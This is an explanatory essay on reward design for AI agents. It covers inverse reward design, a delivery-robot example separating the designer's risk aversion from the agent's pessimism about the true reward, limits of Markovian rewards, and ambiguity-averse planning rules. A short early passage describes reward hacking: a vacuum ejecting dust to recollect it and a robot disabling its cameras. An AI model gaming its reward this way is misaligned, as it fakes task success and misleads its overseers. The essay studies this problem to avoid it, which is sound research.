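# Separating a designer's risk aversion from an agent's pessimism about the true reward

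## Written rewards, intended rewards and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, and in much of the theory of artificial agents, a designer specifies what she wants by writing a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome the agent might bring about. The agent then acts to make that number as high as possible. The written reward often differs from what the designer wants, and an agent that allows for this faces two kinds of uncertainty. It may not know what its action will lead to, and it may not know how much the designer would value the result. The designer may dislike gambling on results and want the agent to respect that preference. How cautious the agent should be about its uncertainty over her wishes is a separate question. Her risk aversion and the agent's caution about her wishes are easy to confuse because both make the agent hold back.

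### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap between written and intended rewards with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for those and tests the robot on them. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive straight into it.

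Other failures can occur in ordinary environments. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its cameras. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats this old example. Such behavior is usually called reward hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how designers commonly try to write a better reward. They specify a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and edit the reward by hand to remove the unwanted incentive. They stop when the behaviour looks right in the situations they checked. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that human preferences are too complex to codify, and they prove that under certain conditions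 a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward over outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe. Even if those conditions don't hold, the agent is still optimising a stand-in for what the designer wants.

The proxy reward is the reward function the designer wrote down. The true reward is the function that ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as she wants them ranked. The agent is not given the true reward, but the proxy provides information about it.

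Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. Designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. Given Alice's proxy, and given that she tested it on grass and dirt, the robot can work out which candidates for the true reward would have made her proxy a sensible choice. A candidate with a heavy penalty for lava qualifies, and so does one with no penalty, because both lead to the same driving where there is no lava. Her proxy is therefore good evidence about grass and almost no evidence about lava. Each candidate is a reward hypothesis, and the probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses after seeing the evidence are its posterior. If no hypothesis is close to the true reward, the method will not find it.

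### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the reward

In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson introduces decisions without certainty with the example of a commuter choosing between the train and the car. The train may run late, and an accident may block the road. The commuter clearly wants to arrive on time, but it is uncertain which action will get her there. This is outcome risk, the chance involved in what an action will bring about, whatever the true reward is.

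Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, imagine a user, again called Alice, whose assistant buys plane tickets. She first writes a reward that penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover, so she adds a penalty for stops. The assistant switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten that she also dislikes flying overnight and would pay $3 to avoid it. The assistant never chose an overnight flight while she was testing, so nothing prompted her to mention it. The next time, the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket.

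When the assistant buys the ticket, it knows the price, the number of stops and the departure time, but not whether Alice minds them. This is reward uncertainty, which is doubt about which reward hypothesis is true even when the outcome is known. Mindermann and colleagues have the assistant ask Alice to choose between a reward that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight, and her answer removes much of this uncertainty. Questions about preferences don't reduce uncertainty about outcomes, such as whether the commuter's train is late.

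Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build a similar separation into their mathematics. They treat the world's response to actions, its starting state, and the true reward as random. A designer may be uncertain about the world because she lacks facts, which they call empirical uncertainty, or because she hasn't worked out how to write the facts she has into a program, which they call specification uncertainty. Uncertainty about the true reward is only specification uncertainty, because they assume that a person with enough time could write down her own preferences.

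They also treat all these probabilities as the designer's, before she has deliberated. The more common reading is that they are the agent's, which is the reading needed when a robot has to act on a posterior. The designer's and the agent's probabilities can differ a good deal. Alice may know perfectly well what she thinks about night flights while the assistant has no idea, or she may find out what she thinks only when somebody asks her.

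An older distinction sounds similar but is different. Economists, following Frank Knight, speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of uncertainty (or ambiguity) when she does not, as in a bet on a football match that may depend on a star striker's injury. That distinction concerns how well she knows the probabilities, not what they are about. The probability that the road is blocked may be known or unknown, and the same is true of probabilities about Alice's feelings toward night flights.

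*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that combines these distinctions. A player sees two transparent boxes, each holding ten coloured marbles, and picks one. A marble is drawn at random from that box, and its colour determines the payoff. In some rounds the player does not know the payoff for a blue marble, so, as with the overnight ticket, the uncertainty is about what a known object is worth. Grau-Moya and colleagues class this case as ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse player assumes the worst about blue. But if the player assigns equal probabilities to a blue marble being worth −1, 0 or +1, the box with blue marbles has an average payoff of zero. A player who cares only about averages is then indifferent between it and the other box, whose known payoffs also average zero. Once the player has probabilities for what the marbles are worth,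 it can include that uncertainty in the average like any other chance. An agent with a posterior over reward hypotheses has such probabilities. It may have reasons to distrust them, but being uncertain about the reward does not by itself mean that it lacks them.

### Utility and the dislike of gambles

Decision theory's standard tool for measuring a designer's attitude to gambles is the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The scale is arbitrary because multiplying every utility by the same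 positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no preference, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average amount. It is relative to a quantity, such as money or cups of coffee, and a person can be risk-averse in one quantity but not in another. For someone who maximises expected utility, risk aversion in a quantity means that her utility function is concave in it, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Suppose she can have 50 units for sure or toss a coin for either nothing or 100. Compared with the sure 50, the toss gives her equal chances of gaining or losing 50 units. She prefers the sure 50 because the gain would add less utility than the loss would remove.

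Stefánsson emphasizes that someone can therefore be risk-averse in units such as pounds while being completely indifferent to risk in utility. Someone who follows expected utility theory does not care whether she gets a sure outcome with utility 5 or a gamble whose expected utility is 5. She may still refuse an even bet to win or lose £5,000, and keep refusing if the prize rises a little, because each extra pound is worth less to her the more she has. Her utilities already reflect any dislike of gambling before they are averaged.

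Critics dispute whether this describes people well. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry contrasts a coffee lover who cannot tolerate more than one cup with another who would enjoy each of several cups equally but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for sure to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory represents both with a flattening curve, although only the first finds the second cup less valuable, and critics think the theory loses something by not distinguishing them. For an agent that must choose as its designer would, the true reward has to reproduce the preference for the sure cup, whatever its psychological source.

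The certainty equivalent expresses a gamble's value to a person in ordinary units. It is the sure amount that she judges exactly as good as the gamble. For a risk-averse person, it is below the gamble's average, and the difference is how much of the average she would give up to avoid the risk.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a designer values x parcels delivered by her robot at √x. The square root is concave, so each extra parcel adds less value. The first 25 parcels are worth 5 to her, and the next 75 add another 5.

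One of the robot's routes, G, crosses a bridge that is known to be open half the time, so the robot delivers either 100 parcels or none, for an average of 50. The expected utility is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, and since √25 = 5, the certainty equivalent is 25 parcels. Two safe routes deliver 36 and 16 parcels for certain, with utilities of 6 and 4. The designer therefore prefers the sure 36 to G, although G delivers 14 more parcels on average, and prefers G to the sure 16. She strongly dislikes the gamble, but she would still choose it over any sure delivery of fewer than 25 parcels. Doubling all the utilities and adding 3 would give 15 for the sure 36, 13 for G and 11 for the sure 16, with the same ranking and the same certainty equivalent.

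Cargo N consists of 100 boxes on an open road, and they will certainly arrive. The boxes are of a kind that never appeared when the designer tested her reward, such as empty crates going back to the depot. Her proxy reward counts boxes, and every box in the tests was a customer's parcel, so the proxy fits two reward hypotheses equally well. Under one, the crates count as much as parcels, and the load has utility √100 = 10. Under the other, they count for nothing, and the load has utility 0. The robot's posterior gives each hypothesis probability one half.

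| Option | What arrives | Utility to the designer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 16 | 16 parcels | 4 | 4 |
| Sure 36 | 36 parcels | 6 | 6 |
| Route G | 100 parcels or 0, even chances | 10 or 0, depending on the bridge | 5 |
| Cargo N | 100 crates for certain | 10 or 0, depending on what she wants | 5 |

The designer wants a robot that takes the sure 36 over G, and she can express her dislike of G in either the reward or the planning rule. She can write √x into the reward and let the robot maximise the average, or she can write a reward that counts parcels and give the robot a planning rule that marks down any option whose value varies. Either robot can choose correctly between the sure 36 and G, but the marking-down rule also applies to N, about which the designer has expressed no attitude. If she uses that rule on top of √x, the robot counts her dislike of G twice.

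Marklund and colleagues measure an agent's performance by a single average over both outcomes and rewards. N and G have the same average, so this measure gives the robot no reason to be warier of N than of G. Yet the two cases differ in ways that the average does not capture. Over a year of trips, G's good days will roughly balance its bad ones, while if the crates count for nothing, every trip with crates is wasted. The designer could also settle whether the crates count by telling the robot, but nothing she says will open the bridge. These differences tempt people to add pessimism, a rule that gives extra weight to the reward hypotheses under which a plan does badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot a rule of this kind to keep it out of the lava, and they concede that such a robot will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

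## How a designer's risk aversion is written into a reward

If the reward is √x, where x is the number of parcels delivered, the delivery robot will choose a sure 36 parcels over route G, which has an even chance of delivering 100 or none, as long as it makes only one trip. Most robots make many trips and collect a reward after each one. The square root then has to apply to the total, which standard reinforcement learning doesn't track. Some designers also have attitudes to risk that no function of the total can reproduce.

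### Why a curve is enough for one trip

Suppose a designer always prefers m parcels for certain to an even chance of d more or d fewer. If she ranks gambles by the average of a utility function u, this means that

u(m) > ½u(m − d) + ½u(m + d).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives u(m) − u(m − d) > u(m + d) − u(m), so the d parcels just below m add more utility than the d parcels just above it. If this holds for every m and d, the curve keeps flattening as it rises, so u is concave. Conversely, if u is concave, a gamble has less utility on average than receiving its average amount for certain.

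The numbers on the curve come from the designer's attitude to gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form, built the scale roughly as follows. The designer starts with two fixed points, say 0 for no parcels and 10 for 100 parcels. For each amount in between, she states what chance of 100 parcels, with nothing otherwise, she would find exactly as good as that amount for certain. She answers 40% for 16 parcels, 50% for 25 and 60% for 36. Multiplied by ten, her answers are 4, 5 and 6, the square roots of the numbers of parcels.

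Suppose she is offered a gamble that the interview left out, an even chance of 64 parcels or 16. She considers 64 parcels as good as an 80% chance of 100, and 16 as good as a 40% chance of 100. If she doesn't mind swapping each result for its equivalent, the gamble becomes a 60% chance of 100 parcels, which she already considers as good as a sure 36. Averaging the utilities gives the same answer, since ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, the utility of 36 parcels. The gamble averages 40 parcels, so she would give up 4 on average to avoid the risk.

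A planner that maximises average utility therefore works out, for each option, what chance of 100 parcels she would consider equally good, and picks the option with the highest chance. If a further deduction for risk changed any of the robot's choices, it would replace those choices with options she likes less.

The swap in the middle of this argument is an assumption, called independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever that chance is. Some people's choices violate this assumption, even though it sounds harmless.

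### Taking the root trip by trip

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives a reward at every step and tries to maximize the sum of these rewards, called the return. The designer values a plan at the square root of the total parcels delivered, so rewarding each trip with the square root of its own parcels misrepresents the designer's preferences. Two trips of 50 parcels would score √50 + √50, or about 14.1, while a trip of 100 followed by an empty one would score 10. The designer values both plans at 10, because both deliver 100 parcels.

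Taking the square root of each trip's deliveries also rewards spreading parcels evenly across trips. Two trips of 36 parcels score 12, while 100 parcels on the first trip and none on the second score 10, so the robot chooses the even trips and delivers 28 fewer parcels. Both outcomes are certain, so this preference can't be risk aversion.

The per-trip root also mismeasures real risks. Suppose each of two trips brings 100 parcels or none, with equal probability. If one bridge decides both trips, the robot delivers 200 parcels or nothing, which the designer values at ½√200, or about 7.07. If the trips use separate bridges, good luck on one can make up for bad luck on the other, and the value rises to ¼√200 + ½√100, or about 8.54. The certainty equivalents are 50 parcels with one bridge and about 73 with separate bridges. The per-trip root scores both arrangements at 10 because it is applied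 to each trip separately.

A designer might want deliveries spread evenly over time, perhaps because customers are waiting every day. That preference also belongs in the reward, but it is about timing, and she can hold it strongly while caring little about risk. Economists have long treated the two preferences separately. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe a formula by Epstein and Zin in which one parameter sets how readily a person shifts consumption between periods and another sets her risk aversion.

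A small grid world in *Decoupling Time and Risk* by Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) shows how much attitudes to time and risk interact. An agent commits to one of six targets at increasing distances. The second pays 70 or nothing, the fourth a guaranteed 20, and the last 40 or 30. Moghimi and colleagues computed the best target for three levels of risk aversion under exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and it was different for each of the six combinations. Exponential discounting shrinks rewards by the same fraction at every step, while hyperbolic discounting shrinks them by a larger fraction early on and a smaller one later. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic moved the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to farther ones. A designer who tries to express both attitudes with one per-step curve is therefore likely to get at least one of them wrong.

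### The right choice depends on the running total

Suppose the robot is at the depot, choosing between the sure 36 and G. If it has delivered nothing so far, the designer prefers the sure 36, which is worth 6 to her, while G is worth 5. If it has already delivered 300 parcels, she prefers G. The sure option would bring the total to 336, worth about 18.33, while G would bring it to 400 or leave it at 300, which is worth ½√400 + ½√300, or about 18.66.

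Her preference changes early, at a total of about 8.6 parcels, so the robot goes to the bridge once nine are in hand. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the standard measure of how sharply a utility curve bends at a point, which is minus the second derivative divided by the first. For √x it equals 1/(2x), which is 0.01 at 50 parcels and about 0.0014 at 350, so the same 100-parcel gamble troubles her much less once she has a few hundred.

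This causes a problem for an agent that bases its decisions only on its location. Suppose the morning brings 300 parcels or none, with equal chances, and in the afternoon the robot chooses between the 36 and G. Always taking the 36 earns an average utility of about 12.17, and always taking G earns 11.83. Taking G after a good morning and the 36 after a bad one earns 12.33. Adapting to the morning's total therefore raises the certainty equivalent from about 148 parcels to 152. The depot looks the same after either morning, so the robot can adapt only if it remembers the morning.

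### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, cannot reproduce the designer's preferences. Let r(x) be the reward for delivering x parcels on a trip, added up over trips without discounting. The plans "50 then 50" and "100 then 0" deliver the same total, so they must score the same, which requires r(50) + r(50) = r(100) + r(0). Going from 0 to 50 parcels must then add as much reward as going from 50 to 100. The same kind of condition holds for every other pair of plans with equal totals, so r must be linear and therefore cannot express risk aversion.

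Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study infinitely long tasks with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every possible course of events in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. No Markovian reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's, or to the exponential or quadratic functions of it that are common in economics. The discount condition excludes few practical cases, since practitioners usually set the factor at 0.9 or higher.

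The theorem covers every sequence of situations and actions, including many that a given environment would never allow. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each situation. There the situation reveals the history, so a reward can apply any curve to the total. A single delivery trip is such a tree, which is why √x caused no trouble in the one-trip case. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and her reward would stop working if she moved the robot to another environment. Needing that knowledge is a serious problem for a robot that learns its surroundings as it goes, but less so for a delivery fleet on mapped roads.

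Bowling and colleagues derive the same limit from preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for every history, but a Markovian reward requires one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same experience in front of two prospects A and B multiplies the difference in their values by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the experience. The delivery designer's preferences violate this axiom. If A is the sure 36 and B is G, A is ahead by 1 at the start but behind by about 0.33 after 300 parcels, which would require a negative factor.

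The extra factor in the axiom allows for one family of risk-averse designers. Suppose a designer values x parcels at 1 − e^(−0.02x). If she already has w parcels, the differences in value between her options are multiplied by e^(−0.02w), so their order never changes. Whether she starts with no parcels or 300, G is worth about 28 more parcels to her, and she always takes the sure 36. A Markovian reward can express her attitude if the discount can depend on how many parcels each trip brings. Skalse and Abate's theorem excludes this because it keeps the discount fixed.

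With a fixed discount, the best choice can depend on the time step even under exponential utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz repeat an example of Jaquette's in which an agent with this utility chooses between two gambles in each round, and rewards lose half their weight at each step. The riskier gamble has the higher average. The agent does best by taking the cautious gamble in the first round and the riskier one in every later round, because discounting shrinks the later stakes so much that the utility curve is nearly straight over them.

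A designer can sometimes check in advance whether her task has this problem. For known finite environments, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether any Markovian reward captures a given task and construct one if it exists.

### Adding the running total to the state

If the robot's state includes the number of parcels delivered so far, both the reward and the robot's actions can depend on that number. The designer then gives no reward along the way and, at the end, a reward equal to the square root of the total number delivered. The robot maximises the average of this reward.

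The planner works backwards. For the afternoon in the example, it values "at the depot with 0 parcels" at 6, from taking the 36, and "at the depot with 300" at 18.66, from taking G. Each has probability one half after the morning, so the day is worth 12.33. No plan can do better, and the planner finds this value without calculating a spread. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report the general theorem, from work by Bäuerle and Rieder, that under mild conditions there is an optimal plan that depends only on the enlarged state. That state consists of the ordinary situation, the reward accumulated so far and the current discount weight.

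*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that the designer can reward the agent at each step, instead of only at the end, with the change in the utility of the total. Two trips of 50 parcels then earn about 7.07 and 2.93, and a trip of 100 followed by an empty one earns 10 and 0. Both plans now score 10, as they should. The second 50 parcels earn less than the first because the robot already had 50. Spreading out the reward also helps learning, since agents often struggle with a reward that arrives only once.

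With discounting, the ranking of gambles must also stay the same when every total is multiplied by the discount factor. The square root meets this condition. For tasks that never end, the proof by Pires and colleagues also requires a limit on how steep the curve can get, which the square root fails because its slope grows without bound near zero. Moghimi and colleagues remove the first condition for tasks of known length by letting the plan depend on the time as well as the total. For endless tasks and smooth curves, they prove that the agent loses only a bounded amount if it follows the designer's risk attitude up to some horizon and ignores risk after that. The reason is the same as in Jaquette's example.

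The main drawback is that the planning problem gets larger. A robot with 20 locations and totals from 0 to 1,000 parcels has 20,020 combinations to plan for instead of 20. Learning agents also have to experience a wide range of totals. Pires and colleagues trained agents on 4-by-4 grids to produce a requested return, and found it essential to start the training runs from randomly chosen totals. The agents came reasonably close to their targets, averaging 6.95 when asked for a return of 7 and −1.85 when asked for −2. Each agent could also pursue a different target without retraining, by starting from a different total.

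The agent must also know the total after deployment. A delivery robot can count parcels, but if a person scored each trip during training, someone has to keep scoring afterwards or a learned model has to predict the scores. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses this problem. When the agent can't observe the total at all, the solution is more complex. In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015), the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the total and the hidden part of its situation.

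The method also works for curves that don't flatten. Suppose a contract pays only if at least 300 parcels arrive, so the designer cares only about reaching 300. *R2L* (2025) handles such goals by recording how much the agent still has to earn, which turns the chance of reaching the threshold into an ordinary expected reward.

### Attitudes that no utility function can hold

So far the designer has followed expected utility theory. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that the theory leaves no room for risk aversion if utility measures how much a person likes each result. The critics made a similar complaint about the two coffee lovers. A curve could still reproduce what both of them chose, but no curve can reproduce the choices Maurice Allais described in 1953.

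Allais offered two pairs of bets. In the first pair, bet A is $1 million for certain, and bet B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, bet C is an 11% chance of $1 million and bet D a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people choose A over B and D over C. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

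0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

and preferring D to C requires exactly the reverse. No curve satisfies both, however it bends. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that both bets in a pair share, worth $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. By independence, a shared part shouldn't affect the choice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows these choices. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², gains that are far from certain count for much less. In the table, utility is the square root of the amount in millions.

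| Bet | Average utility | Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B: 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 1.114 | 0.992 |
| C: 11% $1 million | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| D: 10% $5 million | 0.224 | 0.022 |

Maximizing the average means choosing B and D, while maximizing the risk-weighted version means choosing A and D, as most people do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory also reweights the probabilities, typically giving small chances too much weight and large ones too little. It measures results as gains and losses relative to a reference point.

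Someone who tries to draw the curve of a designer like this can easily get it wrong. Suppose a second delivery designer values every parcel equally but weights a chance p as p², so that a chance p of 100 parcels is worth 100p² parcels to her. Asked what chance of 100 parcels matches a sure 16, 25 or 36, she answers 40%, 50% and 60%, just as the first designer did. The interviewer therefore draws the same square root curve and gives her robot the same reward as the first designer's.

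The robot then makes mistakes. With 300 parcels in hand, this designer values G at 325 and the sure option at 336, so she prefers the sure option, but with the square root as its reward the robot goes to the bridge. She values the even chance of 64 or 16 parcels at 28, but under the square root it is worth 36. Fitting r from her choices would require gambles of several different shapes.

Her true reward must value a whole gamble, meaning all the possible totals and their probabilities, because no average of values assigned to single totals gives her ranking. Pires and colleagues prove that even with the running total in the state, no reward reproduces an objective that isn't an expected utility. Some objectives can nearly be reduced to expected utility. If a designer cares about the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, the planner can pick a threshold, find the plan with the smallest average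 shortfall below it, and repeat this for many thresholds. Each round is an ordinary expected-utility problem. A valuation of whole gambles could also express a dislike of uncertainty about value itself, which is different from disliking an unreliable bridge.

Researchers disagree about whether a designer's reward should include the Allais pattern. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing between stating a goal and the behaviour people show in pursuing it. On that view, a designer who picks A and D has made a mistake, and her robot needn't copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues think an agent acting as someone's representative should copy that person's attitude to risk, and they stress that real people rarely maximise expected utility. They also admit that it is hard to tell a real weighting of probabilities from a mistake in reasoning about them. The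 sensible course is to show the designer the two inequalities. If she wants to change one of her choices, a curve is enough. If she understands the conflict and keeps both choices, a robot built on a curve will sometimes act against her considered wishes.

Keeping both choices makes planning harder. Suppose the first pair is played in two stages. She has an 89% chance of simply receiving $1 million. Otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the first stage, she plans to take the certain million, because that plan amounts to bet A, which she prefers to bet B. But if she reaches the choice, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores (10/11)² × √5, or about 1.85, so she now wants the gamble. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent when solving it again later leaves the original plan optimal, so this problem is not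 time-consistent. A robot working for her has to compare complete plans from the start, and she has to tell it whether to keep to its plan or choose again if it reaches the second stage.

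## Keeping doubt about the reward in a layer of its own

The designer's dislike of route G belongs in her utility function, and a robot with the right function can choose between G and a safe route without another rule. With cargo N, the robot has several candidate functions and doesn't know which one is hers, so it needs a way to combine them. To keep outcome risk separate from reward uncertainty, it can first compute each route's expected utility under each candidate, then apply any caution about her wishes only to those expected utilities.

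### The two-layer formula

Number the reward hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, with posterior probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃. Hypothesis i supplies a utility function uᵢ. For a given plan, the robot averages uᵢ over everything chance may bring, which gives the plan's expected utility Uᵢ under that hypothesis. It then values the plan at

V = p₁φ(U₁) + p₂φ(U₂) + p₃φ(U₃) + …

The inner layer consists of the expected utilities U₁, U₂, U₃, and the curvature of the uᵢ represents the designer's risk aversion. The outer layer consists of the posterior probabilities and an increasing function φ, which may be curved. If φ is linear, V ranks plans by the posterior average of the Uᵢ, and the robot behaves as though it had a single reward, the posterior average of the uᵢ. If φ is concave, the robot is pessimistic, so a plan loses more value from a hypothesis under which it does badly than it gains from an equally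 likely one under which it does well by the same margin.

In the exponential function φ(U) = −e^(−αU), α sets the strength of the pessimism. Route G has an expected utility of 5 under both hypotheses, because they differ only over crates, so the robot treats G as equal to a sure utility of 5 whatever α is. Cargo N has utility 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. It is as good as a sure utility of 2.83 when α = 0.2, 0.69 when α = 1, and 0.14 when α = 5. As α grows, the value of N approaches 0, its value under the worse hypothesis, so the worst-case rule is the limit of the exponential rule for large α.

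In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) proposed the formula for people who are unsure of the odds. They start from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg in which one of three events, A, B or C, will happen. A has probability 1/3, and B and C share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a prize on A to the same prize on B, but also prefer it on "B or C" to "A or C". The first choice makes sense only if B is less likely than A, and the second only if B is more likely.

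A concave φ allows both choices. Suppose the prize has utility 3, and the person thinks B is equally likely to have all of the 2/3 probability or none of it. A prize on A has an expected utility of 1 in either case, while a prize on B has 2 or 0. Both average 1, so a concave φ favours A. A prize on "B or C" has 2 in either case, while a prize on "A or C" has 1 or 3. These also average 2, so a concave φ favours "B or C".

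Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. First, when the odds are known, the person maximises the average of a utility function u. Second, when she bets on which set of odds is right, she maximises the average of another function, v, using her own probabilities. Third, she treats any gamble with unknown odds as a bet that pays, for each possible set of odds, the gamble's certainty equivalent under those odds. If the expected utility under one set of odds is U, the certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(U), the amount whose utility is U. She values that amount at v(u⁻¹(U)), so φ(U) = v(u⁻¹(U)).

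φ therefore compares two attitudes. It is concave exactly when v bends more than u, meaning that she dislikes betting on which odds are right more than she dislikes betting at known odds. It is linear when the two attitudes are the same, even if both are strongly risk-averse. An engineer who wants no extra caution about crates might mistakenly have the robot average certainty equivalents in parcels. Cargo N is then worth 100 or 0 parcels, which averages 50, while G stays at 25. With u = √x, this rule amounts to φ(U) = U², which is convex, so the robot seeks out cargo whose value it doubts. Averaging utilities instead would add no extra caution, and would value N at 25 parcels, the same as G.

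Klibanoff and colleagues note that the inner layer could use a rank-dependent rule, which reweights probabilities as Buchak's does, instead of expected utility. They conjecture that any attitude with well-defined certainty equivalents would also work. The scheme therefore fits the delivery designer who weights a chance p as p². Under every hypothesis, the robot values each gamble as she would, and then it applies φ.

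### From unknown odds to unknown rewards

In Klibanoff and colleagues' model, a person has one utility function, u, and several candidate sets of odds, while a robot with reward hypotheses has several utility functions and often one agreed set of odds. The formula looks the same in both cases, but rescaling affects them differently. If the person rescales u, say by doubling it and adding 3, she can adjust φ to match, and all her choices stay the same. Each reward hypothesis can be rescaled separately, and a single φ can't compensate for all of the changes at once. The delivery example avoids this problem because both hypotheses value parcels at √x, so the value of crates can be measured in sure parcels on the same scale under each. Hypotheses about lava usually have no such common scale.

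In the economic model, u, v and the probabilities all belong to one person. In the robot's case, each uᵢ is a guess about the designer's attitudes, the probabilities are the robot's, and someone has to choose φ. People disagree about whether φ then expresses anything that deserves respect or is only a setting.

### How inverse reward design reaches its posterior

The best-known planner with pessimism about the reward is the one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built in 2017. Its posterior puts into a formula the assumption that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the settings she has in mind. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain on a path. If a proxy w̃ leads to average feature counts f in the training environment, and the true weights are w, then

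P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·f).

Here w·f is the true value of the behaviour, and β sets how reliably she picks good proxies. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·f) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so it measures how well she could have done if w were the true reward.

An example shows why Z(w) matters. Suppose Alice's test map offers two paths to the target, one of six dirt cells and a shortcut of two dirt cells and two grass cells. She can write either of two proxies, one leading to each path, and she writes the one for the dirt path. If grass is bad, scoring −3 a cell to dirt's −1, the dirt path scores −6 and the shortcut −8. If grass is no worse than dirt, they score −6 and −4. The dirt path scores the same under both hypotheses, so its score alone can't distinguish them. But Z(w) also includes the shortcut's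 score, so with β = 1 she would write this proxy with probability 0.88 if grass is bad and 0.12 if it isn't. Starting from equal probabilities, the robot ends up 88% sure that grass is bad.

The lava weight drops out of the calculation because neither path crosses lava. Adding 5 to every path's score under one hypothesis also changes nothing, because the extra factor appears in both the exponential and Z(w) and cancels.

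Z(w) is hard to compute in realistic cases because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited set of proxies. The other sums over paths instead of proxies, which amounts to inferring Alice's reward as if she had given β demonstrations of the driving her proxy produces.

### Two worst-case rules and the Lavaland test

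With a posterior in hand, the robot could plan for the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this because it reduces the posterior to its mean. If the robot thinks lava as likely to be good as bad, lava averages out as harmless and the robot drives through it. They instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and guard against the worst of them, in one of two ways. The whole-path rule picks the path with the highest worst-case total,

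max over paths of min over w of w·f(path).

The per-step rule takes the worst case separately at every cell and adds up the results,

max over paths of the sum over cells of min over w of w·f(cell).

With either rule, the number of samples affects how cautious the robot is. A hypothesis with a 1% posterior probability has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples and about a 99% chance in 500. Once it is in the set, it counts as much as any other. Klibanoff and colleagues similarly object that, in worst-case rules in economics, the set of possibilities combines what a person believes with how much she dislikes not knowing.

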